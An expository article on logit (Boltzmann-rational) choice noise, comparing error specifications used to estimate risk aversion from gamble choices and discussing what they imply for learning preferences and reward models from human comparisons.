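# Logit choice noise in the economics of risk and Boltzmann-rational models in reward learning

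## Noisy choices and the logit formula

The logit model gives the probability that a person will choose each of the available options. Each option has a value, and the probability of choosing it is proportional to the exponential of precision times value, where precision is a number that sets how closely choices follow values. Economists who study risk use the model to estimate people's risk aversion from the gambles they pick. AI researchers in reward learning use it to infer what a person wants from their behaviour or their comparisons between pairs of outputs. They call it Boltzmann rationality or, for two options, the Bradley–Terry model.

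### People change their answers

Both fields need a formula with randomness in it because people do not give stable answers. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee found this in 1951, when they repeatedly offered the same bets to the same people, and experimenters have kept finding it since. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, lists four experiments from 1989 to 1998 in which people switched a good deal even though only minutes separated the repeats. Their wealth and the other risks they faced did not change in that time, whereas they might have changed in some studies that left days between repeats.

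In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) had 155 people choose between 47 pairs of gambles four times in one session, without learning the outcomes. Two answers from the same person to the same question matched 80.7% of the time. In a second experiment, 28 people went through 72 other pairs twelve times over three days, and their answers matched 76.0% of the time. Earlier studies with similar gambles had found 89.8% and 79%. Experimenters usually shuffle the questions between rounds, and a gamble might look better or worse depending on what came just before it. Spicer and colleagues therefore ran some rounds in the same order and others in a different one, and found that this made no difference.

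Answers became more consistent with practice, but not better by the usual measure. In the first experiment, people shifted from the gamble with the higher average payout towards the one with the smaller chance of the worst prize.

### The formula

In this literature, a lottery is a list of possible prizes with a probability for each. A utility function gives each prize a number for how much a person values it. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the prizes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that prize.

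Suppose a person's utility for money is the square root of the amount in pounds. A sure £36 has utility 6. An even chance of £100 or nothing has expected utility 5, half of 10, although it pays £50 on average. This person is risk averse and, in textbook expected utility theory, takes the £36 every time.

The logit model replaces "every time" with a choice probability: the share of occasions on which the person would pick an option if the same question kept coming up. For two options A and B with values v(A) and v(B), and precision λ (reward learning often writes β),

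P(A) = exp(λv(A)) / [exp(λv(A)) + exp(λv(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[v(A) − v(B)]))

The second form shows that only the difference between the values matters. Here the difference is 1, and the probabilities are as follows.

| Precision | Chance of taking the sure £36 | Chance that two answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 60.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| without limit | 100% | 100% |

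At precision zero, the person picks each option half the time, whatever the options are. As precision grows without limit, the probability of picking the better option approaches 1, as in the textbook theory. The last column assumes that the second answer does not depend on the first. Then an agreement rate of 80.7% corresponds to someone who picks the better option about 89% of the time, which requires precision times gap to be about 2.1. This conversion is rough because real experiments mix easy pairs with hard ones.

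With more than two options the formula is

P(i) = exp(λv(i)) / Σ exp(λv(j))

where the sum runs over everything on offer. Suppose a third option joins the first two, an even chance of £64 or nothing, with expected utility 4. At precision 1 the probabilities become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The odds between the sure £36 and the £100 gamble are still 2.72 to 1, as they were before. And 9% of the time the person takes an even chance of £64 while an even chance of £100 is sitting on the table, which is hard to believe of anybody.

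### Two ways to derive it

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 by assuming that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available, and that no option has probability zero. Economists call the first assumption the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it fails when options closely resemble each other.

Pick any option r as a yardstick and let w(x) be the odds of x against r when every option is available, so that w(x) = P(x)/P(r). The odds of x against y are then w(x)/w(y), because P(r) cancels. By Luce's axiom the same odds hold in every smaller menu, so in any menu that contains x, each option y has probability P(x) × w(y)/w(x). The probabilities in the menu must add up to 1:

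P(x) × [Σ w(y)] / w(x) = 1, and therefore P(x) = w(x) / Σ w(y)

The weights form a ratio scale, as lengths do. Doubling all of them leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, since the factor cancels, but choice behaviour determines the ratio of one weight to another. Any positive number is the exponential of some real number, so we can write w(x) as exp(λv(x)) without assuming anything more. The claim that v is the expected utility of a lottery is a further assumption, which Luce's axiom does not support and which anyone who fits the model to gambles has to make.

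Economists more often start from random utility, as Daniel McFadden did in 1974. Each option gets a total, v(i) + ε(i), where ε(i) is a random shock, and the person picks the option with the highest total. The logit formula follows if the shocks are independent and each has a Gumbel distribution. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, which statisticians use to model extremes such as a river's highest level in a year. The probability that a Gumbel shock falls below x is exp(−exp(−x/σ)), where σ sets the spread.

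To see why, hold the shock of option i at some value e. A rival j loses if its own shock is below v(i) − v(j) + e. Write t for exp(−e/σ), and the probability of that is

exp(−t × exp([v(j) − v(i)]/σ))

Because the shocks are independent, the probability that all the rivals lose is the product of such terms, which is exp(−tS), where S is the sum of exp([v(j) − v(i)]/σ) over the rivals. Now let e vary again. When e is a Gumbel shock, t has the density exp(−t) on the positive numbers, so the probability that option i wins is

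∫ exp(−t) exp(−tS) dt = 1 / (1 + S)

Multiplying the numerator and denominator by exp(v(i)/σ) gives the logit formula, with precision λ = 1/σ, the inverse of the spread of the shocks. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the two-option case with σ = 1 as the choice model behind reward models, the networks developers train on human comparisons to score a language model's answers.

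The shocks can instead follow the more familiar normal distribution, which John Hey and Chris Orme used in a well-known 1994 study of gambles. In this version, called the probit model, the difference between the two shocks is also normal, so the probability of choosing A is the area under a standard normal curve up to [v(A) − v(B)]/s, where s is the standard deviation of that difference. In *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, Chen and Liu (2026) defend the Gumbel assumption as an approximation to the normal one, with slightly heavier tails that allow for more aberrant behaviour.

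Suppose the difference between shocks has the same standard deviation in the logit and probit models. When precision times the value gap is 1, the probability of choosing the better option is 73.1% under logit and 70.9% under probit, and it would take a lot of data to tell the two models apart. When the product is 8, the person picks the worse option about once in 3,000 tries under logit and about once in 190,000 under probit. A single absurd answer to an easy question can therefore shift probit estimates far more than logit estimates.

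### Only the product of precision and value

The formula depends on precision and value only through their product. Values of 6 and 5 with precision 1 give a 73.1% chance of choosing the sure £36, as do values of 12 and 10 with precision 0.5, or 60 and 50 with precision 0.1. We therefore cannot distinguish someone who cares little but chooses carefully from someone who cares enormously but chooses carelessly, however many choices of this kind we observe. Adding the same constant to every value also leaves the probabilities unchanged. In econometric terms, choices identify the product λv up to an added constant, but not λ or v separately.

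If a person's precision is the same in two choices, the analyst can learn the ratio of the two value gaps, for example that one is three times the other. Such ratios are enough to trace the curve of a utility function. To learn more than ratios, the analyst has to fix a unit. Chen and Liu set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of the largest prize at 1, then estimate the size of the noise alongside the curve. Zeng and colleagues instead fix the size of the noise in their reward-model formula and let the reward take whatever scale fits the data. They add that the data identify a single reward function only if someone supplies the reward of a reference option.

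The unit of utility is a matter of convenience for one person, but it matters when comparing people, as an example from Wilcox shows. Economists often describe risk aversion by a single coefficient. The textbook utility function raises money to the power of one minus the coefficient, then divides the result by one minus the coefficient. Square-root utility has a coefficient of one half, so the textbook version is twice the square root. At precision 1, that doubling raises the chance of choosing the sure £36 from 73% to 88%. The multiplier is different for a person with a different coefficient. In a model with one precision for everybody, dropping the division therefore amounts to giving each person a different precision that depends on their attitude to risk.

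### What the noise could be

The obvious interpretation is that the shock is a mistake. The person has stable values and sometimes misjudges them, through what Wilcox calls computational, perceptual or evaluative noise. But Wilcox also reports that microeconometricians usually assume the person sees the shock and the analyst does not. On that view, the person may have been right to choose both the gamble yesterday and the sure money today, because their mood or circumstances had changed.

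Limited attention is a further candidate. Working out which option is better takes effort, and people may stop early (theories of rational inattention build on this idea). Zeng and colleagues describe a model that can represent such limits, in which the person chooses probabilities so as to maximise expected reward minus a penalty for departing from a default pattern of choice. With the most common penalty, the solution is

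P(i) = d(i) exp(λv(i)) / Σ d(j) exp(λv(j))

where d(i) is the default share of option i and a heavier penalty means a lower λ. If all the default shares are equal this is the ordinary logit model, which maximum-entropy arguments also produce.

The best evidence against mistakes of a constant size comes from questions with a clearly right answer. *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* (Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 2010) revisits an experiment published by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden in 1998, in which 92 people answered 45 questions twice. In 40 of the questions, each lottery had some advantage over the other, and people changed their answer in 676 of 3,680 repeats, or 18.4%. In the other five, one lottery dominated, usually because it had a slightly higher chance of the best prize and a slightly lower chance of the worst. People chose the inferior lottery in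 13 of 920 choices, under 1.5%. The gaps in expected value were mostly smaller in those five questions, so constant-sized mistakes should, if anything, have been more common there.

Changing tastes explain the result easily, since anyone who prefers more money to less picks the dominant lottery however their other tastes change. But the result does not rule out mistakes as an explanation for noisy choices. Loomes and colleagues concede that people might spot and discard a dominated lottery before they weigh the options.

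*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) gives evidence against explaining noisy choices by mistakes or changing tastes. When questions were repeated at intervals without warning, 90% of subjects gave differing answers to at least one question. When subjects were told beforehand that they would get the same question three times in a row, 71% did. A mood or a miscalculation seems unlikely to change within seconds. Most of the switchers (79%) said afterwards that they had switched on purpose, typically to hedge, and 29% of subjects paid a small fee at least once to have a computer toss a coin for them. Adamo and Coricelli repeated the experiment in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice* and found corresponding switching rates of 84% and 65%.

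Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their test assumes shocks stay the same across consecutive repeats of a question. If a new shock is drawn at each repeat, the test does not rule out random utility. Another of their findings is harder to reconcile with the logit model, whatever the source of the noise. People switched almost only on questions where neither lottery was clearly better, and those were not always the questions with the closest expected utilities. The difference in expected utility predicted switching poorly, yet in the logit model it is the only feature of a pair of options that affects choice probabilities.

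Some switching may not be noise, because a person who is indifferent between two lotteries can pick either at any time without error. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, had 308 people choose five times from each of 15 menus. About a quarter behaved throughout as if maximising one stable ranking, and around half of that group were indifferent between at least two lotteries. The other three quarters did not behave this way, so indifference alone does not explain their choices.

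### Why the reading matters

None of this matters much for predicting the next choice, but it matters a great deal for learning what someone values. Suppose an observer has seen a person take the sure £36 on 73% of occasions and the £100 gamble on the other 27%. The observer has fitted a value of 6 to the sure amount and 5 to the gamble, with precision 1, and must now choose for the person.

If the noise is error, the person's average utility is 5.73, and an observer who always hands over the £36 raises it to 6. If the noise is taste that the observer cannot see, the gamble was better on the occasions when the person took it. Average utility, including the taste shocks, is then ln(e⁶ + e⁵), about 6.31 (leaving out the mean of the shocks, which is the same either way), and an observer who always hands over the £36 cuts it to 6. The data and the fitted values are the same in both cases, but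 always handing over the £36 helps the person only if the noise is error. Someone who values the two options equally but takes the sure money 73% of the time out of habit would also produce the same data, and an observer who fits the plain logit model would mistake the habit for a preference.

More choices of the same kind cannot settle whether people switch by mistake or on purpose, so some researchers collect another kind of evidence. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) suspect that people's first answers about lotteries contain mistakes, so they show people which of their choices conflict with the axioms of expected utility and let them reconsider. This procedure makes sense if at least some of the inconsistency is error, but it is poorly suited to someone who switched on purpose.

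Reward modelling raises the same problem. If 27% of raters choose the answer that the majority rejected, the fitted reward is the same whether those raters chose by mistake, wanted something different or didn't finish reading. A developer who then trains a language model to produce the highest-scoring answer is in effect treating the minority's choices as mistakes.

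## Ways to attach error to choices between gambles

Expected utility theory, prospect theory and the other main theories of risky choice pick out one option from each pair, ties aside, and give no probability of choosing the other. Anyone who estimates risk aversion from real choices therefore has to add an error specification, which is an assumption about where randomness enters and how it is distributed. The logit model applied to expected utilities is one such specification, and economists use several others.

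Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave 212 people a list of ten choices between two gambles. Option A paid $2.00 or $1.60, option B paid $3.85 or $0.10, and the chance of the better prize in each rose from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Under expected utility, a person switches from A to B at most once, and the row where they switch gives a range for their risk aversion. But 28 people went back to A after choosing B. No degree of risk aversion fits those answers, so the analyst can't estimate these people's risk aversion without an error specification.

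Answers pooled from many people also vary because people differ. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) points out that nobody can test expected utility on such data without some restriction on how the randomness arises.

### Constant relative risk aversion

Comparing error specifications requires a utility function, and economists most often use one with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA). This is the textbook function from the previous section. For a prize z and a coefficient ρ,

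u(z) = z^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ), or ln z when ρ = 1

A person with a coefficient of zero cares only about the average payout. Positive coefficients mean risk aversion and negative ones mean risk seeking. In Holt and Laury's list, a person who picks A four times and then switches to B has a coefficient between −0.15 and 0.15, and one who picks A six times before switching has one between 0.41 and 0.68.

Under constant relative risk aversion, multiplying every prize by k multiplies all utilities by k^(1−ρ) (or adds the same amount to each, when ρ = 1), so the ranking of gambles doesn't change. For someone with a coefficient of 0.5, whose utility is twice the square root of the prize, an even chance of £50 or £150 is worth £93.30 for sure, 6.7% less than its average payout. An even chance of £5,000 or £15,000 is worth £9,330, again 6.7% less. This person therefore prefers £100 for sure to the smaller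 gamble and £10,000 for sure to the larger one, but how often they choose the sure money depends on the error specification.

### Differences, ratios and ranges

Strong utility is the assumption behind the ordinary logit and probit models. If V(A) and V(B) are the expected utilities of two options,

P(A) = F(λ[V(A) − V(B)])

where F is a curve that turns the value gap into a probability. A logistic curve gives logit and a normal curve gives probit. The idea goes back to Gustav Fechner's nineteenth-century psychophysics, and many economists call it Fechner error: people perceive value imprecisely, so they confuse values that lie close together. John Hey and Chris Orme made it popular in economics in 1994. Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, report that models of this type, including logit and probit, are still the ones analysts use most for recovering risk preferences.

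Strong utility, by definition, has the same precision for every pair of gambles. So if a person picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they pick A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. This property is called strong stochastic transitivity.

Suppose someone with a coefficient of 0.5 chooses between £100 for sure and an even chance of £50 or £150. The sure £100 has utility 20, while the gamble's prizes have utilities 14.14 and 24.49, which average 19.32. The gap is 0.68, so at precision 1 logit gives a 66.4% chance of choosing the sure money.

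Holt and Laury used strict utility instead:

P(A) = V(A)^λ / [V(A)^λ + V(B)^λ]

They wrote the exponent as 1/μ, where μ measures noise. The formula also satisfies Luce's axiom, but it weights each option by V to the power λ instead of ordinary logit's exp(λV), so the choice probability depends on the ratio of the two values. In *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making under Risk*, Drichoutis and Lusk (2014) point out that a model often labelled "Luce" is strong utility with a logistic curve.

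Holt and Laury added noise partly because real choices did not switch from A to B as abruptly as the theory predicts. They also wanted to know whether a fall in noise alone could explain people's greater caution at high stakes. For the pair above, under strict utility with precision 1, the probability of choosing the sure £100 is 20/(20 + 19.32), or 50.9%.

Choice probabilities under strict utility depend on the zero point of utility, which is arbitrary in expected utility theory. Adding 100 to every utility doesn't change any preference, but it moves the probability in the example from 50.9% to 50.1%. The formula also requires positive values, whereas CRRA utilities in the textbook form are negative when the coefficient is above 1.

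Wilcox proposed contextual utility in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2011. It divides the value gap by the range of utilities in the pair:

P(A) = F(λ[V(A) − V(B)] / [u(best prize) − u(worst prize)])

The best and worst prizes are the highest and lowest across both options. In the example, the utility range is 24.49 − 14.14 = 10.35, the scaled gap is 0.066, and at precision 1 the person takes the sure £100 51.6% of the time. The zero point and unit of utility don't affect the result, because both cancel.

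Wilcox borrowed the idea from experiments on perception. In the 1950s, psychologists found that listeners asked to identify tones confused the same target tones more often when the whole set covered a wider range. In much of this work, the spread of the errors was roughly proportional to the range. Wilcox's other reason was that under strong utility, a person with a higher coefficient of risk aversion may choose the risky option more often. Dividing by the range prevents this when all the gambles share the same three prizes.

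Dividing by the range can violate strong stochastic transitivity, as Wilcox shows with a person who cares only about average payouts. Lottery C averages 162 with prizes from 0 to 200, D averages 160 with prizes from 100 to 300, and E averages 150 with prizes from 100 to 400. D's average is 10 higher than E's, and their combined prizes span a range of 300. C's average is 12 higher than E's, but their combined range is 400. Since 10/300 is larger than 12/400, this person picks D over E more reliably than C over E, even though C has the highest average.

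An unlikely prize also widens the range as much as a likely one would. Suppose precision is 10.35, so that contextual utility gives the same 66.4% chance of choosing the sure £100 as strong utility does in the example. If the gamble then gains a 0.1% chance of paying nothing, with the remaining probability split evenly between £50 and £150, it becomes slightly worse. But the range grows from 10.35 to 24.49, and the chance of choosing the sure £100 falls to 57%. It is hard to believe that such a remote possibility would make people so much less reliable.

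### Raising the stakes

Multiplying every prize by 100 makes the choice one between £10,000 for sure and an even chance of £5,000 or £15,000. With a coefficient of 0.5, every utility becomes ten times as large.

| Error specification | Chance of £100 for sure, precision 1 | Chance of £10,000 for sure, precision 1 | Precision that gives 66.4% at the lower stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utility | 66.4% | 99.9% | 1 |
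| Strict utility | 50.9% | 50.9% | 19.7 |
| Contextual utility | 51.6% | 51.6% | 10.4 |

Under strong utility, the gap grows from 0.68 to 6.8 while the noise stays the same size, so a person who was hesitant now chooses the gamble with higher utility almost every time. Under strict and contextual utility, the factor of ten cancels and the choice probabilities don't change. The effect under strong utility reverses if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is above 1. Larger prizes then shrink the gap in utility, and the model predicts that people choose almost at random when the prizes are very large.

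Entering the original prizes in pence has the same effect as multiplying them by 100. An analyst who switches from pounds to pence must therefore cut precision from 1 to 0.1 to keep the strong-utility prediction at 66.4%.

The last column of the table shows why precision is not comparable across specifications. A precision of 1 means moderately reliable choice under strong utility and nearly random choice under the other two. Even within strong utility, the estimate depends on whether the curve is normal or logistic. When Drichoutis and Lusk replaced the normal curve with the logistic one, their noise estimate fell from 0.43 to 0.23, while the estimated CRRA coefficient stayed at 0.68.

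When Holt and Laury multiplied the prizes by 20 and paid in cash, 84 of 150 people chose the safe option more often than they had at low stakes, and 20 chose it less often. The average number of safe choices out of ten rose from about 5.2 to 6.0. Neither strict nor contextual utility can produce this shift when combined with CRRA. Strong utility with CRRA does not explain it well either, because a larger utility gap makes the switch from the safe option A to the risky option B sharper but leaves its midpoint where it was, whereas in the experiment the whole curve moved towards A.

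Holt and Laury concluded that relative risk aversion itself rises with the stakes. They kept strict utility and replaced CRRA with a function that has one more parameter,

u(z) = [1 − exp(−a z^(1−r))] / a

This function fitted choices over prizes from a few dollars to several hundred, with r = 0.269, a = 0.029 and a noise parameter of 0.134 (a precision of about 7.5). When the larger prizes were only hypothetical, people behaved much as they had at low stakes.

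### Random tastes and slips

Strong, strict and contextual utility all give a person one fixed utility function and put noise into the comparison of options. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1995 that the tastes themselves vary. In their random preference model,

P(A) = Pr[V(A; ρ) ≥ V(B; ρ)]

where the person draws a new ρ for each choice. Wilcox pictures an urn full of utility functions. The person draws one, uses it to value both options without error, picks the better one and puts the function back. The spread of tastes in the urn takes over the job of precision.

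In the running example, the gamble's average payout equals the sure £100, so the person takes the sure money when the drawn coefficient is positive (risk-averse) and the gamble when it is negative (risk-seeking). If the coefficient is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, 84% of draws are positive, so the person takes the £100 84% of the time. Multiplying the prizes by 100 doesn't change this percentage, because CRRA rankings don't depend on the scale of the prizes. If all the coefficients that can be drawn are positive, the person always takes the sure money.

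Random preferences also rule out some patterns that added noise can create, because the person follows one complete ranking at each choice. Under expected utility, for example, strong and contextual utility can both produce an apparent common ratio effect, but random preferences cannot. This effect is a shift towards the riskier option when the chances of winning shrink by the same proportion.

Blavatskyy (2011), in *Stronger Utility*, objects that random preferences permit cycles, which experimenters rarely see. Suppose a person chooses by drawing one of three equally likely rankings: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. The person then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

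A tremble is a simpler addition. With probability ω the person's attention lapses or their finger slips, and they choose at random. Otherwise they choose with the probability P*(A) that the rest of the model gives:

P(A) = (1 − ω)P*(A) + ω/2

However attractive an option is, its probability cannot exceed 1 − ω/2. (Blavatskyy defines a tremble as choosing the opposite of what one intended, which gives the same model with a number half as large.)

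Trembles alone can't explain all the randomness in people's choices. If they had caused all the switching in Loomes and Sugden's 1998 experiment, people would have picked the inferior lottery about 10% of the time when one lottery dominated the other, but they did so less than 1.5% of the time. Economists therefore usually add a small tremble to one of the other specifications. Wilcox estimated the tremble probability ω at about 4.5% when combined with strong utility.

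### Gambles that are worse in every respect

Anyone who prefers more money to less should prefer an even chance of £50 or £150 to an even chance of £49 or £149. But with a coefficient of 0.5 and precision set at the matching values in the table, strong, strict and contextual utility all give the worse gamble about a 47% chance of being chosen. The gap in expected utility is small, and the formulas don't account for the fact that the better gamble has no disadvantage.

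Strong and contextual utility differ more clearly when both options are sure amounts. Offered £100 or £99, the same person takes the £99 about 47% of the time under strong utility. Contextual utility divides the difference in utility between the options by the range of utilities in the pair. For two sure amounts, the difference equals the range, so the ratio is always 1. At precision 10.35, the person chooses the smaller amount about once in 31,000 tries, whether it is £99 or £1.

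Under random preferences, nobody ever picks the dominated gamble, because every utility function in the model ranks it lower. This is closer to real behaviour but slightly too strict. In an experiment that Hey published in 2001, people picked the dominated option in 24 of 1,590 choices, or 1.5%. A single such choice would rule the model out, because the model gives it probability zero. Analysts therefore add a tremble, a small chance of choosing at random. When Wilcox fitted strong utility to Hey's data, he let only the tremble produce choices of dominated options.

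Blavatskyy changed the scale of the error instead. His version divides the difference in expected utility between the options by the difference between two other lotteries. The first is the worst lottery that dominates or equals each option, and the second is the best lottery that each option dominates or equals. If the choice is between a certain £100 and an even chance of £50 or £150, the first lottery is an even chance of £100 or £150, and the second is an even chance of £50 or £100. The expected utilities of these two lotteries differ by 5.18, half the range that contextual utility uses.

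When one option dominates the other, the constructed lotteries are the two options themselves and the scaled gap is exactly 1. One parameter then sets how rarely people choose the dominated option, and difficult choices can stay noisy. Blavatskyy fitted the models separately to each of the 53 people in Hey's experiment. With expected utility, his version fitted significantly better than strong utility for 22 people and significantly better than contextual utility for 10. It did not fit significantly worse than either model for anyone.

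### Predicting choices over new prizes

A specification can fit the data closely just because it is flexible, so Wilcox also tested how well each one predicted choices over sets of prizes that he had left out of the fitting. He used the Hey–Orme data, in which 80 people chose between lotteries with prizes of £0, £10, £20 and £30. Each lottery pair used three of the four prizes, and Hey and Orme repeated the same pairs of probabilities with each set of three. Because the probabilities are the same, if a model fails on a new set, the change in prizes must be the cause.

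Wilcox estimated the models on choices between lotteries from two sets of prizes (£0, £10 and £20, and £0, £10 and £30), then predicted choices for a third set (£10, £20 and £30). Prediction was difficult because people took the safer lottery 76% of the time on the two estimation sets but 38% of the time on the third. Wilcox estimated the utility of each prize from the data instead of assuming CRRA, which cannot describe someone who is cautious over small prizes and bold over larger ones. The models also allowed tastes and precision to differ between people.

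He combined each error specification with two theories of preference, expected utility and rank-dependent utility. In the second, people replace probabilities with decision weights that depend on how a prize ranks among the others. He scored each combination by its log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the choices people made. Values closer to zero are better. A coin toss would score about −8,318 on all three sets and −2,773 on the held-out one.

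| Theory of preference | Error specification | Fit on all three prize sets | Prediction of the held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Strong utility | −5,311 | −2,409 |
| Expected utility | Strict utility | −5,449 | −2,373 |
| Expected utility | Contextual utility | −5,297 | −2,303 |
| Expected utility | Random preferences | −5,348 | −2,357 |
| Rank-dependent utility | Strong utility | −5,208 | −2,395 |
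| Rank-dependent utility | Strict utility | −5,306 | −2,450 |
| Rank-dependent utility | Contextual utility | −5,190 | −2,281 |
| Rank-dependent utility | Random preferences | −5,218 | −2,336 |

On the data used for fitting, the theory of preference mattered more than the error specification. Moving from expected to rank-dependent utility improved the fit by 107 points with contextual utility, 104 with strong utility and 130 with random preferences. Strict utility fitted much worse than these three specifications. Among the three, changing the error specification gained at most 51 points, when random preferences were replaced by contextual utility under expected utility. Moving from strong to contextual utility gained only 14.

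On the held-out prizes, the error specification mattered far more than the theory of preference. Replacing strong with contextual utility gained 107 points under expected utility and 113 under rank-dependent utility, while changing the theory gained at most 21 and made strict utility's predictions worse. Contextual utility predicted significantly better than every competitor under both theories. The improvement is still modest for any single choice. Under expected utility, the model's typical probability for the choice a person made rose from 54.8% to 56.2%.

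Drichoutis and Lusk got more mixed results with a different test. They gave Holt and Laury's list to 100 Greek students at two levels of stakes and dropped 16 who chose the smaller sure amount in the last row. Then they fitted one set of parameters to all but one student, predicted the remaining student's twenty choices, and repeated this for each student. Contextual utility predicted best under expected utility, but strict utility predicted best under rank-dependent utility, where it had been the worst predictor in Wilcox's test. Their best model overall was a mixture that allowed some choices to follow each theory, with contextual utility as the error. Drichoutis and Lusk predicted the choices of new people facing familiar gambles, whereas Wilcox predicted those of the same people facing new prizes.

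Their estimates of risk aversion under rank-dependent utility varied widely with the error specification, which is more worrying than the change in ranking. The coefficient was about 0.65 with strong utility, close to zero with contextual utility and −0.50 with strict utility, so the same choices gave a utility function that was clearly risk averse, roughly neutral or clearly risk seeking. Under expected utility, the coefficient stayed between 0.58 and 0.68 whichever error specification they used. Rank-dependent utility predicted no better than expected utility when combined with strong utility, but gained 53 points of log-likelihood when combined with strict utility.

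Wilcox (2015) ran an experiment to compare the simple logit with three models whose noise varies from one pair of gambles to another. The three were contextual utility, decision field theory (in which people mentally sample the possible prizes while deciding), and a model that builds on work by Fishburn and Blavatskyy. All three predicted new choices better than the simple logit.

Under strong utility, estimates of risk aversion can depend greatly on whether the analyst assumes that everyone has the same noise level. In *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, Keffert and Schweizer (2024) re-analysed choices that Andersen and colleagues had published in 2008. They included a model of their own, which adds noise to the amount of money that would make each option as good as the best one. When everyone had the same noise level, people's estimated CRRA coefficients under strong utility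 fell in a narrow range, because the size of the utility gaps changes so much with the coefficient that one noise level suits only people with similar attitudes to risk. When each person had their own noise level, the coefficients from strong utility mostly agreed with those from the money-based model and from random preferences. Wilcox had let precision differ between people in the Hey–Orme test, so a common noise level cannot explain why strong utility predicted worse than contextual utility there.

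## When greater risk aversion predicts riskier choices

People with a higher coefficient of relative risk aversion should take fewer risks. Under strong utility, the specification behind ordinary logit and probit, the predicted share of risky choices falls only up to a certain level of risk aversion and then rises. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, demonstrate this with a choice between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise.

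The gamble averages $6.90, so someone who cares only about average payouts prefers it. Someone with CRRA utility is indifferent at a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.185 and prefers the $5 at any higher coefficient. The table adds logit noise with precision 1.

| Coefficient | Sure amount worth as much as the gamble | Utility gap in favour of the $5 | Chance of taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
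| 0 | $6.90 | −1.90 | 87.0% |
| 0.185 | $5.00 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | $2.80 | 1.12 | 24.5% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | 1.27 | 22.0% |
| 1 | $1.51 | 1.20 | 23.1% |
| 2 | $1.11 | 0.70 | 33.1% |
| 5 | $1.03 | 0.22 | 44.4% |

The more risk-averse a person is, the less money the gamble is worth to them. To someone with a risk-aversion coefficient of 5, it is worth only three cents more than its worst prize. Yet the model predicts that this person turns down a sure $5 for the gamble 44% of the time, twice as often as someone with a coefficient of 0.75.

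### Why the curve turns

The gap in the third column is the product of two quantities. Write R for the range of utilities in the pair, u(60) − u(1), and s for how far up that range the $5 sits:

s = [u(5) − u(1)] / [u(60) − u(1)]

The sure $5 then has utility u(1) + sR. The gamble has expected utility u(1) + 0.1R, because it pays its top prize with probability 0.1. The utility of the sure $5 minus the expected utility of the gamble is therefore R × (s − 0.1).

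Risk aversion raises s, from 0.07 at a coefficient of zero to 0.39 at 1 and 0.81 at 2. This rise reflects caution, since for a cautious person $5 is already most of the way to $60 in utility. But R falls over the same coefficients, from 59 to 4.1 and then to 0.98. The rise in s has the larger effect up to a coefficient of 0.75, after which the fall in R outweighs it and the predicted choices become riskier.

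R falls because the textbook utility function is scaled by convention so that its slope at $1 is 1, whatever the coefficient of risk aversion, ρ. The slope at a prize z is z^(−ρ), so at $5 it is 0.45 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.0003 for ρ = 5. For a very risk-averse person the function is almost flat above the first few dollars, while the noise stays the same size. With ρ = 5, utility rises by only a quarter of a unit between $1 and $60, so a person offered $60 for sure or $1 for sure would choose the $1 in 44% of cases.

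The person's preferences don't require utility to have a slope of 1 at $1. We can multiply everyone's utility by 5^ρ, which moves the point of unit slope to $5 without changing how anyone ranks gambles. At precision 1, the chance of taking the gamble then falls from 87% at a risk-aversion coefficient of zero to 7.5% at 0.5, 1.4% at 0.75 and 0.2% at 1, and it keeps falling at higher coefficients. The upturn comes from the scale of the utility function, which expected utility theory does not fix.

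### Stochastically more risk averse

Wilcox had already found this problem in a narrower class of gambles, while trying to define when one person is more risk averse than another if both choose noisily. His definition uses pairs of lotteries in which one is a mean-preserving spread of the other, meaning that it has the same average payout but with probability moved from the middle towards the extremes. Anne is stochastically more risk averse than Bob if, in every such pair, she is more likely than Bob to choose the safer lottery.

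The $60 gamble averages $6.90, so it is a spread of a sure $6.90 but not of a sure $5. At precision 1, the chance of choosing the gamble over $6.90 is 50% at a risk-aversion coefficient of zero, 13% at 0.5 and 32% at 2. So a person with a coefficient of 2 is more risk averse than one with 0.5 in the usual sense, but not in Wilcox's.

The usual sense of "more risk averse" comes from John Pratt, who in 1964 measured risk aversion by how sharply the utility function bends relative to its slope. If Anne's function bends more than Bob's by this measure at every prize, Pratt's theorem implies that her s is larger, meaning that she places any middle prize higher up the range between a worse and a better one. The theorem orders ratios of utility differences, but in strong utility the choice probability depends on the difference itself, which can be larger or smaller for Anne than for Bob depending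 on how the analyst scales each function.

Choosing a different scale for utility doesn't reliably fix the problem. Wilcox tried five ways of writing CRRA utility on a pair of lotteries over £0, £50 and £100. Two of them kept the choice probabilities in the right order. One set the range of utility across all prizes in the experiment to 1, and the other set the difference in utility between the two lowest prizes to 1. But all five failed badly on lotteries with the same probabilities over prizes of £50, £100 and £150. The two that had worked depended on the lowest prize being £0.

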